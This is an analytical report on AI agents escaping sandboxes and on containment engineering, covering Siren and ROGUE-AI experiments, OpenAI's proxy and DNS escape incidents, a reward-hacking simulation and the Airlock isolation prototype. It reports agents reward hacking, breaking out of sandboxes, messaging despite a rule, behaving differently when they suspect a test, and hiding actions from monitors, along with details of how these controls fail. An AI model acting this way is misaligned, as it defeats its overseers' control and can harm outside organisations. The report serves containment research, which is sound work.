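A model that recognises an evaluation may behave better than it would in real use. In 67% of scenarios, Sonnet 5.5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. According to Clubic, the range was 43–67% for the four newer models, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The models that suspected a test more often also showed less misuse. Anthropic says it can't tell whether suspicion made them cautious or the same training produced both.

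O'Rahilly says that in other Anthropic experiments, Claude sometimes kept to its limits better when it believed the situation was real, which would mean Siren's rates are, if anything, too high. But Anthropic also took a transcript from one of the incidents involving Irregular, the testing company, edited it to make clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and replayed it. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The replay used one model and one transcript, in which the model was already attacking a target on instructions, so it is weak evidence about routine maintenance work. Neither finding settles how the newer models would behave in a sandbox they believed to be real.

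### Seventy agents and a message board

Siren's published results compare how individual models respond to a flaw. In OpenAI's July case, agents in separate sandboxes found one another through a package proxy and worked together. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated the start of that process in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026).

Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to turn public reports of agent incidents into offline experiments. It treats each report as a claim that some feature of the environment, the hazard, caused the harm. It then runs models both with the hazard and in a matched control that lacks only the hazard. The quantity of interest is the difference

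τ = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard absent)

where the experimenter decides whether the hazard is present. In 108 such replications, five current models made the reported mistake in 18–33% of sessions with the hazard and at most 1% of sessions without it.

For the July case, the researchers put 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in separate containers on an offline network. Half could not finish their task because, according to a note in the workspace, their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. The configuration listed a shared message board. Nobody had told the agents to use it, and no rule forbade it.

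Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests for one, the first 62 seconds after the first agent started. All 35 read other agents' posts. In the matched control, the same configuration line listed a read-only mirror, which is a server that supplies copies of files but doesn't accept uploads. The message board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted on it.

The board stayed in place throughout, so the control tests the effect of pointing agents towards a shared place to write. It suggests that agents with an impossible task often use a channel they know about, but it doesn't show that they will look for one. The July agents took more initiative by making their own board out of storage meant for software packages.

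Wang and colleagues calculate that a difference as large as 11 to zero would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. Their test assumes the 70 agents acted independently, but the agents read one another's posts, so one early request could have prompted several more. It would be fairer to compare whole runs of agents, but the study had only a few.

In another run, the researchers added a rule against messaging other workers, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key (78%) posted anyway, compared with 31% in the run without a rule. The rule did not necessarily cause the increase, because this run also differed in having 100 agents and a prompt with an extra sentence about scoring that does not appear in reports of the incident. Either difference could have made agents more likely to post. The run does show that most agents with a reason to use a service may do so despite a written rule against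 it.

This seems to conflict with Siren, where six rules had a large effect. Model age may explain part of the difference, since Haiku 4.5 is considerably older than the 5.5 series and the older models in Siren also responded less well. Siren's rules also covered what the agent should do when it lacked something, whereas the added ROGUE-AI rule only forbade messaging. Across the wider set of replications, restating a rule left most of the harm in place, but adding a warning about the hazard and its consequence after each tool output lowered harm in all five models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the warning reduced the rate to 2%. An operator can only write such a warning about a known hazard, so it is little help against an unknown flaw in a proxy.

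ROGUE-AI reproduced agents asking for help but not the exchange of help that made the July group effective. The agents in this replication never got what they asked for. Across all the runs, 233 agents held a key, and none opened the board. In July, messages often brought agents help, which presumably gave newcomers a reason to keep reading.

The replication also did not reproduce the sandbox escape, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's own infrastructure that an offline test can't recreate. It is therefore evidence about how coordination starts, but it doesn't show how often a coordinating group would go on to attack its package proxy.

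### The software around the model

OpenAI's preliminary experiments with ExploitGym suggest that an agent's surroundings have a much larger effect. The model compromised infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when it ran with OpenAI's production harness (the agent's runtime) and system prompt (the standing instructions given before the task).

OpenAI's hundredfold fall is a 99% reduction, while Siren's rules reduced reaching outside by 68–96%, or three- to 25-fold. The two results measure different behaviour, so OpenAI's larger reduction isn't evidence that its instructions are better. OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together, so it's unclear from the comparison which of them mattered.

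A ratio also doesn't show how much risk remains. If the original rate were 20%, a hundredfold cut would leave 0.2%, which is still 20 agents in a run of 10,000. OpenAI's finding is more reassuring about its public products than about its internal testing, because testers may not be able to use the production set-up in tests of attacking skill, where they need it most. Instructions that discourage attacks on infrastructure could lower the scores in those tests.

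### A simulation with assumed inputs

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, tried to estimate how much different security controls help by using a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for uncertain quantities many thousands of times and counts the outcomes. They represent an incident like the July one as five stages, and harm to an outside organisation occurs only if all five happen:

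1. The agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score (reward hacking).
2. It gets beyond its assigned environment.
3. It obtains credentials or the ability to run commands there.
4. It keeps that access long enough to act.
5. Monitoring and authorisation fail to stop it before it has an outside effect.

Each stage has a probability that depends on a few inputs between 0 and 1, such as the agent's capability and the weakness of a control. For containment escape, the model computes

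*x* = −2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × isolation weakness

and converts the result into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). Setting every input to its average value gives the approximate probabilities below. Under "layered controls", isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation are all strong.

| Stage | Inputs | Weak controls | Layered controls |
|---|---|---|---|
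| Reward hacking | Capability, reward pressure, task difficulty | 36% | 36% |
| Containment escape | Capability, isolation | 53% | 35% |
| Usable access | Capability, credentials | 46% | 25% |
| Persistence | Capability, monitoring | 32% | 21% |
| Detection failure | Monitoring, authorisation | 75% | 33% |
| All five | | 2.1% | 0.23% |

The full simulation ran each set-up 100,000 times and gave similar results. An incident occurred in 2.5% of runs with weak controls, 1.9% with strong network isolation only, 1.1% with strong monitoring only and 0.3% with layered controls.

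None of the inputs is a measurement. Ozer and colleagues say that they chose the distributions and the numbers in the equations by judgement, and that readers should use the results only to compare controls within the model. Even those comparisons depend heavily on these choices. Monitoring was bound to look more useful than isolation because it affects two stages instead of one and was given larger numbers.

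The equation for escape also limits how much isolation can help. Even with perfect isolation (an isolation weakness of zero), an agent of average capability escapes 29% of the time. The model therefore cannot represent a sandbox with no network card, or a proxy behind a firewall that blocks everything but the package registry. Its finding that isolation alone helps only modestly is close to an assumption built into the equation.

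The researchers varied every coefficient by up to 25% in either direction, 300 times, to check whether their conclusions still held. Layered controls came out best every time. This was almost certain, because the layered set-up is at least as strong as the others on every control, and a 25% change can't turn a helpful control into a harmful one. The size of the benefit is more informative, and it ranged from a 74% to a 98% reduction in incidents.

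That range is probably too optimistic, because the simulation largely leaves out common-cause failure. It draws the strength of isolation, credentials and monitoring separately for each run, so a weak draw for one doesn't make weak draws for the others more likely. In July, a single server provided the exit and the shared storage and held privileged keys. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that one misconfiguration could weaken several controls at once and that their model mostly doesn't allow for this. The model also treats runs as independent, so it leaves out agents that pass on what they learn.

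Ozer and colleagues discuss only one measured figure, which they used to check their simulation afterwards. It comes from an earlier experiment on reward tampering, in which Denison and colleagues saw a model complete a chain of misbehaviour in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.137%. The simulated rate under weak controls is about 18 times higher. Ozer and colleagues accept that the two settings aren't equivalent and claim only that the numbers aren't obviously incompatible, which is a very weak test.

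The five stages are still a useful list of things to measure. Ozer and colleagues suggest calibrating each one with controlled experiments and anonymised incident data. Using Siren's rates directly for the model's escape stage would be a mistake, even though they look like natural candidates.

### Willingness and opportunity

The chance that an agent escapes is roughly the product of two probabilities:

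Pr(escape) = Pr(the agent finds an opening) × Pr(it goes through | it has found one)

Siren makes it as likely as possible that a model can find a hole in the sandbox, then measures how often the model uses it, which researchers call propensity. A result of 21% means that a model reached outside in 21% of sandboxes with an easy hole and a reward behind it. The same model would get out less often if holes were rare or hard to find, but Siren doesn't measure how much less. ROGUE-AI likewise gave its agents a working board and measured whether they used it. In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures agents' ability to break out. Early results showed that frontier models could reliably exploit common configuration mistakes.

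A propensity measured this way is specific to the model and conditions tested. Anthropic ran Siren without the safeguards of its released products and says the rates do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The July agents also worked under conditions that routine maintenance tasks don't reproduce, including very long budgets and messages from hundreds of other agents. Their propensity could have been higher or lower than Siren would have measured.

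Wang and colleagues note that a model that causes no harm in 15 sessions could still have a true rate of harm as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, an agent with no cases of misaligned use in 1,700 scenarios could still have a true rate of up to about 0.2%. That rate is low for one agent, but it could still produce cases of misaligned use in a run as large as OpenAI's in July.

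Kaviani argues for studying models' propensity to escape because they will keep getting better at finding unknown flaws, so patching alone won't contain them. This supports training models to stay inside the sandbox and report flaws, but not relying on them to do so, because greater skill also makes each remaining lapse more dangerous.

Measuring the strength of the boundary itself requires a different kind of test, in which someone tries as hard as possible to break through a real sandbox. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic attacking its own virtualisation software as a test, with the help of pre-release models. Anthropic had also searched transcripts of recent evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through the company's sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, although models had used several misconfigurations. Such a search covers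 real sandboxes, but it can't distinguish a strong boundary from one that no agent seriously tried to break.

According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic does not treat the model's behaviour as a security control in its guidance for customers. It advises them to limit network access to the destinations an agent needs, and warns that permission to connect to a destination covers everything the agent might do there, including things nobody expected.

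## Limiting what a compromised route can reach

An agent that is allowed to contact a package proxy can end up with access to everything behind the proxy, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's proxy failed as a boundary. The blast radius of a component is the set of systems, data and people that an agent could harm after taking over the component. To keep the blast radius small, engineers assume that an agent already controls the permitted service and work out what it could do next, so they don't have to guess which flaw the agent will find.

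Some measures make a proxy harder to take over, while others limit what an agent gains if it succeeds. OpenAI's repair of 5 and 6 July mostly made the proxy harder to take over. The rebuilt proxy could still connect to any outside host, so the next flaw gave agents the same internet access as the last one.

### Removing the route, or freezing what it serves

The most thorough limit is to install everything a task needs before the agent starts. An engineer runs the task in a connected environment without an agent, records the packages and their exact versions, and builds them into the sandbox's image, the set of files each sandbox starts from. The sandbox then needs no network route for packages, so a flaw in the proxy doesn't affect that run. This works better for fixed sets of tasks than for open-ended work.

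Read-only copies are the next best choice. With an ordinary package proxy, a request from inside the sandbox can trigger a connection to the outside. Operators can prevent this by copying packages in advance. A separate machine, which no sandbox can contact, downloads the packages and passes them to a server with no outgoing connections. An agent that took over this server would have access to a large collection of public software but not to the internet.

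The package server's storage has to be read-only at a level the server cannot override. Otherwise an agent that controls the server could change packages that other sandboxes install. Pip's hash check does not prevent this, because by default the same server supplies both the file and the hash. Engineers can instead record the expected hashes in the sandbox image for packages they know about in advance.

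### Narrowing what the proxy can do

If a live proxy has to stay, the most valuable change is to restrict its own outgoing connections. GitLab recommends limiting them to the registries that the proxy serves. A firewall outside the proxy should enforce the rule.

A registry can be misused because it accepts uploads as well as downloads. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on PyPI during a test, as described earlier. The rule should therefore allow only what downloading requires. Most package traffic is encrypted, so a simple firewall can usually identify the host the proxy contacts but can't inspect the requests. Inspecting them requires a second relay that can read them, which is one more server to secure.

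Build clients only download packages, so GitLab also advises operators to block every function these clients never use, including administration, configuration and login token renewal. The block works best on a separate gateway in front of the proxy, so that forbidden requests never reach the proxy's code. It does not limit what an agent can reach once it controls the proxy, and the download function may itself have flaws.

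A package proxy is easier to monitor than most servers because its normal traffic varies little. GitLab describes this traffic as short connections, small downloads and requests that mostly succeed. It suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any use of an administrative function. Agents probably make more mistaken requests than automated builds do, so the alert for missing packages would need a higher threshold. The other alerts should work well in agent sandboxes.

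GitLab's remaining recommendation is to treat any service that untrusted code can contact as internet-facing. This mainly affects priorities, so a company that followed it would patch its package proxy as quickly as its public website.

### Keeping runs apart

Each run should have its own credential, which works only for downloads and expires when the run ends. Operators can then trace a request to one run and revoke that run's access without stopping the others. The credential offers little protection once an agent controls the proxy, because the proxy checks the credentials. The proxy's own keys should therefore be limited in the same way. In July, the proxy's accounts gave access to other parts of OpenAI's research network, which narrower keys would have prevented.

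Runs should also not share writable storage. A client that only installs packages doesn't need to leave files for other clients, so operators lose little by forbidding it. Complete separation is much harder. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which models in separate virtual machines exchanged test secrets through their shared processor. OpenAI responded by adding checks for models that try to coordinate. Putting sensitive runs on different physical machines would remove that channel but use the hardware less efficiently.

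High-risk evaluations should have their own cluster, proxy, accounts and administrators, separate from those used for ordinary training and for the production systems that serve customers. OpenAI's proxy served both training runs and cyber evaluations, so an agent in one could find what an agent in the other had left behind.

High-risk work is hard to identify. The misuse of OpenAI's proxy began with a spreadsheet task and a missing protein file, and a rule based only on the subject of the task would have missed both. By August, OpenAI also considered the model's ability. It applied its strictest safeguards to all cyber-related workloads and to any workload involving Astra, a model it thought might have critical cyber capabilities, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

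### Protecting the rules themselves

An agent that can change its own network rules can undo every limit described so far. Neither the accounts that run sandboxes nor the services that sandboxes contact should therefore have permission to edit those rules. The services are easy to forget because engineers tend to regard them as infrastructure rather than as something an agent might control.

In July, OpenAI's outbound controls still held after an agent took over the virtual machine beneath its sandbox. But agents later gained administrator control of a whole cluster, and an administrator can often change rules that the cluster itself enforces. The next section covers controls on separate hardware, which address this problem.

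### A shared proxy, before and after

Suppose a company runs 1,000 sandboxes, 300 for cyber evaluations and 700 for ordinary training. They all use one package proxy, which needs to reach only two public registries but can contact any host. Fifty servers that build the company's products install packages from the same proxy. The proxy also holds a key to the internal account database.

An agent that takes over the proxy can reach:

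- every public host on the internet
- all 1,000 sandboxes, through the packages they install and the storage they share
- the 50 build servers, and through them the company's products
- the account database, and the systems whose logins it stores

The table applies the limits cumulatively. It assumes that each one works and that something outside the proxy enforces it.

| Limit added | What it removes | What a compromised proxy still reaches |
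|---|---|---|
| Only download functions exposed | Nothing, although a takeover becomes less likely | Everything in the list |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials for each run and for the proxy | The account database | Any public host, 1,000 sandboxes, 50 build servers |
| Firewall that allows the proxy only two registries | The rest of the internet | Two registries, 1,000 sandboxes, 50 build servers |
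| Network rules that neither sandboxes nor proxy can change | The agent's means of undoing the firewall rule | The same as before |
| Separate proxy for cyber evaluations | 700 training sandboxes and 50 build servers | Two registries, 300 sandboxes |
| Separate proxy and storage for each run | 299 sandboxes | Two registries, one sandbox |
| Read-only copies on a server with no outgoing connections | Both registries | One sandbox |
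| Packages installed beforehand | The proxy | Nothing, because there is no proxy |

In this example, the firewall would protect nearly every other organisation on the internet from an agent that controls the proxy, but it would leave the company's own build servers exposed. Separating the cyber evaluations would protect those servers but do little for outsiders. A company that adopted only the limits that protect itself could therefore still be a danger to others.

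Even the last row leaves some connections in place. The sandbox still runs on a host, a trusted program still sends commands in and reads results out, and the environment may still need name lookup or a logging service. Each of these needs the same analysis as the proxy.

### What OpenAI has changed

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one by one. By 18 August, OpenAI had removed some shared services that it considered potentially vulnerable and reduced standing privileges (permissions an account holds all the time). Many workloads had still not moved to the new environments.

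OpenAI set out to remove single points of failure. Its stated aim, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was that compromising one workload or supporting service should not by itself open access to the internet or another internal network.

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, 26 August, explains how. High-risk or untrusted code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. OpenAI chose microVMs, which make escape harder but not impossible, as The Stack reports. Separate layers of network isolation work at the sandbox and across the cluster. OpenAI was also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes could still contact. Technical controls denied high-risk workloads any direct or transitive internet access, so at most they could use a service that supplies cached web pages.

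OpenAI has since attributed the 20 September escape through name lookups to a misconfiguration. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then added blocks at two independent levels, either of which alone should prevent a repeat. It also limited name lookups to a short list of domains and record types. The August design had already called for two layers of network isolation, so either those layers did not yet cover this workload or both allowed the same lookups.

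OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October. Later that month, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline training environment and a large campaign in which OpenAI's own models attacked the new boundaries. The environment gives agents a browser and saved web pages instead of live websites. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". The company plans to keep the restriction until its safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what would meet that standard.

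In the attack campaign, agents received isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure, along with code and configuration details, and tried to reach an outside server or cross internal boundaries. They escaped from virtual machines by combining several flaws. OpenAI had kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services, and that the weaknesses gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI says it has since patched software and tightened the network rules.

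This result is stronger evidence for the argument about transitive reach than the July incident, because it covers several services rather than one product. OpenAI had removed the package proxy, but there were still other ways out through ordinary support services.

In its summary of the campaign, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says that its agents found no internet route "they could easily exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This is a weaker claim than having found no route, and it means that containment depends partly on the monitors and on somebody acting on their alerts in time. In the September case, the alert came within about 15 minutes, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours.

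The agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on, according to Diario TI. The boundary may have become stronger, or these models may have reached the limit of what they could find. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that current ones miss.

By 18 November, OpenAI was describing frontier training without live internet access, in restricted sandboxes and virtual machines, with network and cloud perimeters that isolate the whole cluster from the internet (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the outside connections the company still needed in October for monitoring and operations, unless OpenAI closed them in the meantime or the perimeter has exceptions.

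### Completed, promised and checked

| Change | Status, according to OpenAI | What outsiders have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code | Required since August, with further fixes after the attack campaign | Public records confirm some of the fixes |
| Two layers of network isolation | Described in August, with new blocks on name lookups after 20 September | No outside test reported |
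| Removing or hardening supporting services | Some removed by 18 August, others patched by October | No outside test reported |
| No direct or transitive internet access for high-risk work | In force by August, and extended to all frontier training by October | No outside test reported |
| Continuous attacks by OpenAI's own models | Planned in August, running by November | No outside test reported |

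The public records come from open-source projects. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* lists fixes that OpenAI contributed to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Kata Containers and the software Docker is based on. These fixes show that researchers found and repaired flaws in widely used isolation software, but not how OpenAI has configured that software or whether its layers are independent.

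METR and Redwood Research examined some of OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August. They reviewed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their review does not cover the new network isolation. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The finding matters for isolation because OpenAI's claim about its attack campaign depends on agents being unable to hide from the monitors.

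A proper check would need access to the network itself. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose giving independent evaluators access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, much as inspectors have at nuclear plants and banks. The evaluators would examine which restrictions apply to internal agents and test whether agents can get around them. Assessment would be continuous, with public reports at least every three months.

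The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to hosting such evaluators, though the details are still open. The evaluators' access to data will matter a good deal. Charnock and colleagues point out that, in the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack, investigators could not directly use OpenAI's infrastructure data.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce a safety case before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. In September, OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration. By late October, it was using attack results in the cases used to decide whether training can proceed. A developer that writes and judges its own case still lacks an independent check, but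 a written argument could give outside evaluators something specific to test.

### Realism and broken tasks

In an offline environment, saved pages are good enough for reading and searching, but engineers have to simulate email replies, order processing and pages that change when an agent edits them. A capable model may notice that these are simulated. The Siren experiments suggest that models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test, which can make results from a simulated environment harder to interpret.

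This objection is strongest for tests of how an agent behaves online and weaker for training in programming or mathematics, where a well-stocked sandbox may provide everything that matters. OpenAI's wording, "most evaluation", leaves room for exceptions. A sensible compromise is to work offline by default and allow live access only for questions that need it, with a short list of permitted destinations and a person monitoring it.

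Offline training also delays a model's first contact with the live internet. A model that has only seen saved pages will eventually browse live ones for employees and customers. OpenAI says it relies more heavily on alignment and other system controls as models gain access during deployment. Isolation gives developers time to gather evidence about those controls, but someone still has to test them under realistic conditions before a wide release.

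A more immediate problem is that isolation can break tasks. If an engineer removes a network route and forgets a package or document the task needs, the task becomes impossible, as OpenAI's spreadsheet task did in May, and the agent may look for a way out. Similarly, in the September case, the agent had to identify the author of a blog post and looked for outside access after its search tool returned nothing useful, according to Diario TI.

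A badly prepared offline environment can therefore make an agent more likely to try to get outside it. Engineers can reduce this risk by solving each task themselves inside the closed environment before giving it to an agent. This is practical for a fixed benchmark, but much harder for a large training set that changes every day.

Agents also need an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The reporting tool in the Siren experiments had a similar purpose. Both measures make an agent less likely to test a boundary, but they do not replace the boundary.

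### Stale packages and cost

Frozen copies of software go out of date. An agent may then fail a task because it cannot get a recent version, and the sandbox may contain flaws that newer releases have fixed. GitLab's recommendations do not cover this problem because they are written for a proxy that keeps fetching from live registries.

Old packages can be an advantage in evaluations because, if every model works with the same versions, a difference in scores is less likely to come from a change in the software. A flaw in a package inside a disposable sandbox also matters much less than a flaw in the server, the virtualisation software or the firewall. Operators should therefore keep those three up to date even when they freeze the packages in the sandbox.

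Delaying the import of new packages can also protect the sandboxes. The harmful package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI stayed up for about an hour, so a mirror that waited a day before accepting new releases would not have copied it. The same delay would hold back urgent security fixes. An operator can make exceptions for those, as long as a person or a separate system, not the agent, decides which updates qualify.

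Cost is harder to assess because OpenAI has not said how much its changes cost. It describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused one kind of training for two weeks in August, and the September incident stopped frontier training for another 11 days. These figures include work on monitoring and alignment, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a single firewall rule.

An anonymous OpenAI security engineer argued in September that outsiders underestimate the difficulty of secure sandboxing, because training needs many different tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build and change the environments. The engineer still considered the problem tractable, according to Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

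Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, raised a stronger objection to physically separating data centres from the internet. Research teams would have to work inside the data centres, wherever those were, and he doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. His objection applies to full separation. OpenAI's design keeps some controlled connections, so its researchers can presumably still work remotely.

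Most of the limits in the example are also far cheaper than an offline copy of the web. A company can restrict a proxy's destinations or separate its build servers without moving any staff. It could reasonably start with those limits and reserve the expensive measures for the most capable models.

### Several proxies with the same flaw

Giving each run its own proxy greatly reduces what one compromised proxy can reach. But if all 1,000 proxies run the same software, they share its flaws and are exposed to the common-cause failure described earlier.

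Separate proxies still help, because an agent that takes over one gains no access to the other 999 runs. If the runs share no storage, it also can't tell other agents about the flaw, so each has to find it independently. With 1,000 capable agents, several may do so. The firewall beyond the proxies then becomes the main protection for the outside world, and it has to stop all of them.

Buying proxies from different suppliers gives only partial protection, because different products often contain the same libraries. During its attack campaign, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression library from Google. Brotli is part of Node.js and Bun, which run JavaScript programs, and of Envoy, a network proxy. Products from different suppliers could therefore have had the same flaw.

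According to Diario TI, Brotli's developers corrected the underlying cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew that it was a security flaw, but did not publish repaired versions until 21 October. Operators who installed every official release promptly still had the flaw for those eight months.

A different kind of control, such as a simple firewall, is usually a better second layer than another package proxy. A simple firewall doesn't have to unpack software or interpret registry pages, so it can omit much of the code where a proxy's flaws occur. It should also have its own administrators and configuration.

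## Enforcing network rules outside the agent's machine: prototypes, costs and checks

A network rule gives weak protection if it runs on the same machine as the agent, because an agent that takes over the machine's kernel can switch the rule off. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork, a desktop product that runs an agent's code in a virtual machine, by whether they operate outside the virtual machine's kernel. Two do, and they would keep working even if the agent had full administrator rights inside the virtual machine. The other four run inside, and Anthropic kept them minimal because the outer two provide most of the protection.

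Designers still put some rules inside the agent's machine, because software there has more information about each request. Cowork's allowlist proxy once failed as a boundary for traffic to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to reach. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying that virtual machine's own session token. The second proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, but the agent might take it over there. A separate machine that carries all of the agent's traffic could have the same information without that risk.

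### One request through Airlock

Airlock, a prototype that Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft described in November 2026, gives each agent a separate machine of this kind. They assume that the agent already controls its own virtual machine, including the kernel, and that the host computer may be helping it. They therefore use two virtual machines. The workload machine runs the agent and its tools, and the Airlock machine carries all of the workload machine's network and storage traffic, applies the rules, holds the credentials and writes the log.

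Each virtual machine runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer whose memory the processor protects from all other software, including the host's operating system. An ordinary virtual machine lacks this protection, so anyone who controls the host can read or change its contents. Airlock uses the version designed by the chip company Arm, in which a small layer of firmware controls which memory each virtual machine can use.

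The rules come from OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running and governing agents. OpenShell normally puts the agent in one container with a small program called the broker, and a supervisor in another. The broker intercepts the agent's attempts to open connections and passes them to the supervisor, which decides whether to allow them. The host keeps the two containers apart, so an agent that took over the host could also take over the supervisor. Airlock moves the supervisor into the Airlock machine.

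Suppose an agent wants a file from a package registry that requires a login:

1. The agent tries to open a connection. The broker intercepts the attempt and addresses a request to the supervisor.
2. The workload machine writes the request into a block of memory that only the two virtual machines can use. The firmware notifies the Airlock machine without involving the host.
3. The supervisor compares the destination and the web method with the network policy, and refuses the request if the policy doesn't allow them.
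4. If the policy allows the connection and it is encrypted, the Airlock machine sends a record of it to an append-only ledger outside the computer, and waits for confirmation.
5. The supervisor opens the connection from the Airlock machine's own network card. The agent has only a fake credential, which the supervisor replaces with the real one.
6. The reply returns to the agent through the shared memory.

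An agent that took over the workload machine could replace the broker and forge requests. It still could not reach any new destinations, because the workload machine has no network card and the supervisor checks forged requests the same way as genuine ones. File access works similarly. The agent's entire file system is a directory on the Airlock machine, which checks each request against a list of paths the agent may read or write.

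### What the design has to trust

A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for its security guarantees to hold. Airlock's base includes the processor, the firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, which contains a complete Linux kernel, OpenShell's supervisor, and the programs that serve files and keep the log. The base excludes the host's operating system and the agent's kernel.

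Abdollahi and colleagues wanted a small base and added or extended only about 12,600 lines of code across the whole system. But the Linux kernel underneath is much larger, so the Airlock machine falls well short of Anderson's 1972 requirement that a checking mechanism be small enough to test completely. Airlock's advantage is that the agent can directly access very little of this software. The workload machine has two devices for outside communication, one for network connections and one for files.

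An outsider can use attestation to check what the Airlock machine is running. The firmware issues a signed token containing hashes of the software the virtual machine started with, and the outsider compares them with the expected values. The token includes a fresh challenge, so nobody can pass off an old token as new. In Airlock, the token also covers the rule that the workload machine may share memory only with its partner. An operator can withhold credentials until the token matches. Abdollahi and colleagues imagine a booking website that accepts an agent's reservation only after checking that the agent is confined under a known policy.

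Attestation can identify the software a machine started with, but it can't show whether that software is secure. A package proxy with an undiscovered flaw would produce a correct token even after an agent had exploited the flaw, because the hashes only record how the machine started.

### What the second machine costs

No processor with Arm's protection was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock, so they used an emulator to check that it works. They measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board that imitates the missing hardware features in software. They describe the results as a best-effort approximation.

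| Measurement | Baseline | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to the other machine and back | Two virtual machines signalling through the host, 38.5 microseconds | 9.9 microseconds |
| 64-byte message and echo | Two programs in one virtual machine, 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256-kilobyte message and echo | Two programs in one virtual machine, 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
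| Socket throughput | Two programs in one virtual machine | 51–70% lower |
| Small direct writes to disk | Workload machine with its own disk | 14% higher latency, 13% lower throughput |
| Large direct writes to disk | Workload machine with its own disk | 10% lower throughput |
| Small writes, each forced onto the disk before the next | Workload machine with its own disk | 2.5 times the latency, 35% lower throughput |
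| Twelve agent tasks, average time | OpenShell in one virtual machine, 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |

Signalling between a pair of virtual machines took 38.5 microseconds with one notification method and 9.9 with another. Most sandboxes have no such pair, so the reduction is not a saving over an ordinary sandbox. It matters because a slow signal would have delayed every network and file request.

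Even with the loss of socket throughput, the slowest result was 4.1 gigabits per second, and the board's network card handles only 2.5. Downloads on this board should therefore reach the card's limit before Airlock's. On a server with a much faster card, Airlock might be the limit. Most file operations lost little speed, and reads from the workload machine's own memory cache stayed within 1% of the baseline. Software that requires confirmation of each small write, as many databases do, slows down much more.

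The agent tasks took only 7% longer on average with Airlock because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model. Time spent on local work rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task, so the slowdown would be larger for an agent that compiles code for hours. The averages are also noisy. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock, apparently because the agent happened to take fewer steps in those runs. Abdollahi and colleagues ran each task six times in each set-up and did not check whether the answers were correct.

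Those figures exclude the outside ledger, which raised the average to 95.0 seconds, or 11% above the baseline. Each new encrypted connection waited 259 milliseconds for confirmation, and a task opened about 15. A build that opened 200 connections one after another would wait about 52 seconds.

The baseline for the agent tasks already ran in a trusted execution environment, so the comparison omits some of the overhead of switching to this design from an ordinary container. The Airlock machine also took one of the three processor cores and one of the three gigabytes of memory available in the tests. At that size, an operator with 1,000 agents would need 1,000 gigabytes of memory just for the Airlock machines.

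### Whether Airlock is another single point of failure

All of an agent's traffic passes through one Airlock machine, which by itself is a single point of failure. Abdollahi and colleagues say that if an agent took over this machine, the network rules would no longer be enforced, the credentials would be exposed and later log entries would be untrustworthy. The case for Airlock is that it should be harder to take over than a general-purpose package proxy, and that a takeover should do less damage.

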